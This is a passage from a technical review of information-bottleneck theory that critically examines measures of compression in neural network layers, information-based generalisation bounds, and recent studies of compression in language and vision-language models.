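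A value of 0.3 means that the linear decoder can reconstruct 30% of the variance in this layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The value does not directly measure how much of the original photograph survives.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel. The best predictor of a layer's recoverability was the number of dimensions it had to compress into its output channels. Four layers of one network, ResNet50, have identical shapes but recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The number of dimensions needed to capture 98% of the variance in their inputs was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 times the number of output channels, so the layer with the highest recoverability had the fewest dimensions to compress.

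To measure what training contributes, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same patches. They added four networks trained on CIFAR images, for 13 in all. The average difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 and was negative in ten networks. Several of these averages are below 0.01 in magnitude, which the paper treats as small enough to result from the choice of decoder. Much of the loss therefore comes from the architecture and the layer's input, and someone who saw only a plot for trained weights would wrongly attribute it to learning.

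A small average can also result from changes that cancel out. Giving random weights only the directions that the trained filters pick out raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying only the strengths with which the filters weight those directions lowered it in all 13, as did copying how often each unit is active.

Recoverability and mutual information can rank two layers in opposite orders. Suppose a patch consists of two independent Gaussian numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. One encoder outputs the first number plus noise of variance 1, and another outputs the second plus noise of variance 0.0001. The first encoder conveys 3.3 bits and recovers 98% of the patch's variance, while the second conveys 6.6 bits but recovers only 1%. Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals in 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, using Gaussian models of real layers.

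Their values are also lower bounds, since a larger decoder can often recover more. The method measures what a simple decoder can use, with most weight on the features that vary most. This may be closer than the number of bits to what the next layer can use, but it is not complexity in the sense of the bottleneck curve.

### A procedure for measuring

1. Decide what noise or precision is physically real. It may be the noise of an analogue circuit, noise that the network adds when making predictions, or the 8-bit arithmetic of a phone. Use that value and report it. If the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic without noise, take I(X;U) to be close to log N, and go straight to the last step.
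2. Compute exactly where possible. If the inputs form a complete list and the activations take finitely many values, group the inputs by activation pattern and use the formula above. If the inputs are only a sample, compare their number with the number of possible patterns, and leave out any layer whose estimate is close to log N.
3. Vary every setting that the hardware does not fix, such as bin width, analysis noise or decoder size, over at least a factor of ten. In the one-unit example, going from 2 bins to 30 is enough to create a compression phase. A finding that appears at only some settings should be reported together with those settings.
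4. Report geometric clustering alongside the information. A simple measure is the average distance between activations of the same class, divided by the average distance between classes. Unlike a fixed bin width, this ratio does not change when all the activations grow or shrink together. Compute it for random weights too, to see how much of the clustering came from training.

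## Whether compression explains how well networks generalise

Whether networks compress is one question, and whether compression helps them generalise is another. People who say that it does may mean any of three things:

- Networks with more compressed representations have a smaller generalisation gap on average. The gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data, and one can test the statement by comparing many networks.
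- A theorem limits the gap by an amount that depends on the information in the representation. This takes a proof, and the limit must also be small enough to rule something out.
- Compression causes the smaller gap. To show this, one would have to change how much a network compresses and leave everything else alone.

The mixed correlations in the binary networks of the previous section concern only the average tendency.

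### Counting groups of inputs

An early argument for a theorem starts from the counting that gave the coding rate in the first section. An encoder with complexity I(X;U) sorts the likely inputs into about 2^I(X;U) groups. If the label is yes or no, a decoder can label those groups in M = 2^(2^I(X;U)) ways. For M classifiers fixed in advance, the gap on n training samples is at most about √(ln M / 2n). This suggests that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

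√[(2^I(X;U) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

Shwartz-Ziv and co-authors proposed this bound in 2019. One bit of compression would lower it about as much as doubling the training set. With 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, a 10-bit representation would have a generalisation gap of at most about 10 percentage points. At 17 bits the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer constrains the gap.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, point out that the proof was incomplete and that it treated the encoder as independent of the training data. In practice the encoder and decoder are trained on the same data, and the bound is then false. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and the encoder outputs 1 for training images with label 1 and 0 for every other image. It classifies the training set perfectly but new images no better than chance, so the gap is 50 points.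 Because nearly every new image gives 0, I(X;U) is practically zero, and the bound allows a gap of only 0.7 points. The encoder memorises the training labels in its weights, which I(X;U) does not measure. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had already published a counterexample in 2020.

### Adding the information in the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the argument by measuring the weights too. Let S be the training set and φ the encoder that training produces from it. Their bound has the form

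gap ≤ G₃ √[((I(X;U|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁/√n,

and one may use whichever layer gives the smallest value. The term I(X;U|Y) is the irrelevant information from the first section, and I(φ;S) is the number of bits that the trained encoder reveals about its training set. In the coin-flip example, the encoder reveals every training label, so I(φ;S) is at least n bits and the bound is no longer small. If the encoder comes from other data, as with a pretrained network, I(φ;S) is zero.

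The proof assumes a bounded loss and finitely many inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. Continuous activations can be put in bins, but the bound must then include a penalty for how much the binning changes the loss, so making the bins coarser does not automatically make the bound smaller.

Kawaguchi and colleagues present the change from 2^I(X;U) to a linear term as a major improvement. However, the G terms can be very large for a given n, even though they grow slowly with n. Suppose there are 2^45 equally likely inputs with fixed random labels, the encoder passes every input on unchanged, and the decoder memorises a million of them. The gap is again 50 points. Without the G terms, the formula gives 0.55 points, so those terms must raise it by a factor of about 90.

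The experiments test whether the information terms rank networks correctly, not whether the bound's value is useful. For 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average of I(X;U) over layers had a rank correlation of 0.848 with the gap in loss. The best measure that included the encoder's information reached 0.863. Networks with more information about the input therefore tended to have a larger gap, and including the encoder's information changed the ranking very little. The networks were deterministic, so the estimates rely on noise added for the analysis and share the problems described in the previous section.

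In a second experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks while holding I(X;U) at about half its usual value. The networks' generalisation gaps still varied. These gaps had a correlation of 0.38 with irrelevant information, 0.02 with the encoder's information, and 0.41 with the two together.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, also separate irrelevant information from the total, and prove that encoders with the same I(X;U) can keep different amounts of irrelevant information. In the toy problem from the first section, "word only" and "pitch only" both use 1 bit, but 0.469 bits of the word description are irrelevant, compared with the full bit of the pitch description. Zhang and colleagues penalise both the total and the irrelevant part during training, and report the clearest gains in classification with little data.

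### Describing all the representations together

I(X;U) is an average over single inputs, so it misses any structure that an encoder imposes on all of them at once. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2024) replaces it with the length of a joint description. The n training samples are combined with n test samples, and one code describes all 2n representations. The code comes from a prior distribution over all 2n together, and the description length, MDL, is the divergence of the representations' distribution from that prior.

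The prior must not change when two samples with the same label swap representations, so it cannot treat training samples differently from test samples. If it still describes the list cheaply, the encoder cannot be treating them very differently either. For K classes, the expected gap is at most

2 √[(2 MDL + K + 2) / n],

with MDL in nats and for any decoder. The samples must be independent and the loss must lie between 0 and 1.

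A simpler version of the bound, √(2R/n), where R is the length of a description of the predicted labels, shows why a joint description helps. Consider a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" above some learned threshold. For 100,000 given inputs, a threshold can produce only 100,001 different lists of answers, so identifying the list takes 11.5 nats. With n = 50,000, the gap is at most 2.1 points. Describing the answers one at a time takes up to one bit each, which raises the limit to 167 points. More data would not help, because this description length grows in proportion to n.

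The method also works for deterministic networks with continuous activations, where I(X;U) is infinite. One describes a coarser network instead and adds a small allowance for the difference between the two networks' generalisation gaps. If the activations form tight clusters, the coarser network can use the cluster centres. This connects the bound to the geometric clustering that affects information-plane plots.

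It is still hard to get a useful value from the bound for representations. With ten classes and 50,000 training samples, the bound falls below 100 points only if MDL is under about 9,000 bits for 100,000 representations, or 0.09 bits each. A fixed prior that uses 3.32 bits per image, just enough to identify an MNIST digit, gives a limit of about 600 points. A prior that depends on the class can remove the bits needed for the class, but if it describes each image separately, the encoder can keep only 0.09 further bits per image to keep the bound below 100 points. Sefidgaran and colleagues use the theory mainly to motivate better priors for training, which does not require the bound to have a useful value.

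The theorem allows any encoder, so it also covers several separate encoders if one treats their descriptions together as a single representation. MDL is then the length of a joint description of all the views, and a good prior counts only once the details that the views share. The joint prior for multi-view training in the group's 2025 work follows the same idea.

### A bound computed from the training run

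In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude that networks that compress do generalise, under some conditions. They measure how much a network's weights are compressed instead of its representations. The two are related because a short code for the weights also limits how much information the encoder can hold about the training set.

Nobody knows the best code for millions of weights, so Yang and colleagues use an indirect measure:

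1. Divide the training set into 40 blocks of growing size, and encode the labels of the first block with a uniform guess.
2. Train the network on the blocks so far, encode the next block's labels with its predicted probabilities, and continue until the last block.
3. Add up the code lengths, and subtract the final network's total logarithmic loss on the training set.

The result is the prequential regret. A receiver who has the inputs and the training program can repeat each round of training on the labels decoded so far, and so recover the final weights without being sent them separately. Part of the message must therefore describe the weights, and the regret is a natural candidate for that part.

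Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the weights if the final network gives the true training labels at least as much probability as anyone could who knew only the inputs and the final weights. They argue that this condition holds when many sets of labels lead to the same weights, but say that nobody can verify it directly. The condition seems doubtful for ordinary training with a fixed random seed. Changing one label changes the updates, and almost always some digit of the final weights, so someone could work out the labels from the inputs and weights, and the condition would require a training loss of exactly zero.

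The resulting limit on test error is useless for every network. The code used to derive it must specify which samples form the training set as well as the weights. With ten training and ten test samples, there are 184,756 possible splits, so the code gives any one split and its weights a probability of at most 1 in 184,756. The theorem excludes an outcome only if the probability of a random split producing it is well below that. The most extreme outcome, no training errors and ten test errors, has a probability of exactly 1 in 184,756, so the theorem never excludes a test error of 100%. The same calculation works for every sample size. The version for randomised training has the same defect, at least when the training error is zero.

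The empirical results look much stronger. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same grid of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues. The table compares how well several measures track the gap.

| Measure | Rank correlation, loss | Linear correlation, loss | Linear correlation, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;U), average over layers | 0.848 | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| I(X;U), smallest over layers | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.572 |
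| Irrelevant plus encoder information, smallest over layers | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Prequential regret | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.917 |

The third row shows the best measure from 2023. Yang and colleagues compare the regret with a slightly weaker variant of this measure, but the regret does better than both. On CIFAR-100 they found similarly strong correlations across 99 networks, except for three that had barely learned the task and had negative regret.

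However, the regret is already close to a generalisation gap. Each network encodes labels it has not yet been trained on, so the code length is a sum of losses on unseen data, and step 3 subtracts the training loss. The regret should therefore track the final gap whether or not compression plays a part. It may be a practical way to predict the gap without a test set, but its correlation with the gap is weak evidence that short descriptions explain generalisation.

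### Language models as lossy compression

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) look for the two phases of the 2017 theory in large language models. They mainly study OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training.

Conklin and colleagues take the activation vector of every token in 10,000 passages of web text, in every layer. They scale each vector to length one and compare it with 100 random directions. A softmax turns the similarities into 100 weights that add up to one, and averaging these weights over many tokens gives a distribution. The entropy of this distribution, divided by its maximum, log 100, measures how widely the activations spread. Complexity is the spread over all tokens minus the average spread among activations with the same current token. Relevance is the same difference, but with activations grouped by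 the next token. They repeat the calculation with two, three and four tokens of context on each side.

In the model with 7 billion parameters, complexity and relevance both rose at first. At about the time the training loss levelled off, complexity began to fall slowly while relevance held steady. The 32-billion model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion model oscillated and drifted away from what the paper calls the optimal bound. Size is not the only factor. In Pythia, another open family, the 1.4-billion model showed both phases, while the 6.9-billion model was still in the expansion phase late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had seen too little data.

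They then compared 47 finished models from six families (the paper gives five in one place) on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Lower complexity went with better average scores (a rank correlation of −0.38), while relevance alone did not (0.08). The ratio of relevance to complexity, which the paper calls optimality, had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores. Information about which of two answers people prefer had a stronger correlation, at 0.76. Optimality did not predict how well models followed precise instructions.

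These results concern the directions of activations and are little evidence of how much the models forget. As in other deterministic networks, distinct inputs can keep distinct activations however small the estimate becomes. The estimator discards the lengths of the activation vectors and compares them with only 100 directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. Using 50 directions changed the values but not the two-phase path. The estimator may be good enough for comparing how activations cluster by token, if the text and method are the same for every model.

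The claim that the models approach optimal compression is harder to support. The paper's "bound" is the line where relevance equals complexity, which is generally looser than the true curve, as a footnote acknowledges. The line and the curve coincide at low complexity when the input determines the target, but the current word does not determine the next one. The attempt to compute the true curve failed for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens.

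With a short context, the line is not a valid limit. An activation depends on all the preceding text, so it can contain information about the next word that the current token lacks. The data-processing inequality therefore does not apply, and relevance could exceed complexity.

The ratio also favours low complexity, even among optimal encoders. In the binary example solved earlier, the best encoder has a ratio of 0.63 at a complexity of 0.119 bits and 0.53 at one bit, although both points lie on the curve. A model may therefore have a higher ratio only because its complexity is lower.

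The correlations also don't show what causes better performance. Models from one family share much of their data and training methods, so the 47 models amount to far fewer than 47 independent tests. Better data or longer training could both improve the scores and tighten the clusters. Conklin and colleagues adjust for the number of parameters but not for these factors. A causal test would compare copies of one model trained on the same data with different amounts of compression. The penalties in variational networks come closer to such a test and improved accuracy in several experiments described earlier, but they also add noise and change the geometry of the representation.

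### What models keep

Other evidence shows how much irrelevant information a trained model can retain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer about whether a particular object was present. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the picture from the model's activations or from its logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next words before it chooses one.

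In one test on ordinary photographs, a probe had to tell whether the picture contained a person when the model had been asked about a different object. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was right 94% of the time using the best layer's activations and 92% using several hundred logits, but did no better than chance using only the two highest logits, which amount to "yes" and "no". In artificial scenes with three to ten objects, a probe using the activations estimated the number of background objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for guessing.

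Such a result guarantees a minimum amount of information, which most points on an information plane do not. About half the photographs contain a person, so 92% accuracy means that the logits carry at least about 0.6 bits about whether a person is present. The model computes the logits from its last layer, so that layer must carry at least as much. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers keep only what the answer needs. It does not contradict the paths that Conklin and colleagues measured, because activations can cluster more tightly by token while the remaining differences stay readable.

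This evidence supports only limited conclusions about generalisation, because information that is irrelevant to one question may be needed for the next, and the questions put to a general-purpose model cannot be known in advance. Fedzechkina and colleagues also note that a successful probe shows that information is available but not that the model uses it. They did not test whether models that retain more of this information generalise worse.

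### Redefining compression through synergy

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* keeps the claim that networks compress as they learn, but changes what counts as compression. It builds on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. If Y is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, each bit alone says nothing about Y and both together determine it. For N features, the paper defines synergy as

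I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(all features but i;Y) + I(feature i;Y)].

This is 1 bit in the example, 0 if Y copies one of the two bits, and −1 if the two bits are always equal and Y copies them.

The new complexity term is half the average in this formula, with Y replaced by a version of the network's output that gives more weight to correct predictions. It falls when the network's answers depend less on single features and more on combinations. In the paper's plots, it rose and then fell for all five activation functions tested, including ReLU, while the original measure fell only for tanh. It also fell in residual networks on CIFAR-10, though in the smallest it fell throughout training, with no separate fitting phase. Among residual networks of different depths, those that combined image content with random distortions more synergistically had smaller gaps (correlation −0.79).

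The new term involves only inputs and outputs, so a fall in it does not show that any hidden layer has lost information. The estimates also use bins, which have the problems described earlier, and the plots rescale both axes from 0 to 1, which hides how large the falls are.

The definition itself is a problem for images. The CIFAR-10 analysis reduces each picture to 50 numbers, and any 49 of them are almost certainly enough to identify the picture and therefore the network's output. An exact calculation would then find no positive synergy, so the complexity term could change only with the variety of the outputs and the information in single features.

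The theorem that links the new objective to the original one assumes perfect training accuracy. The outputs then equal the labels, so both terms of the new objective depend only on the data. Their values are therefore the same for a network that generalises as for one that has memorised its training set.
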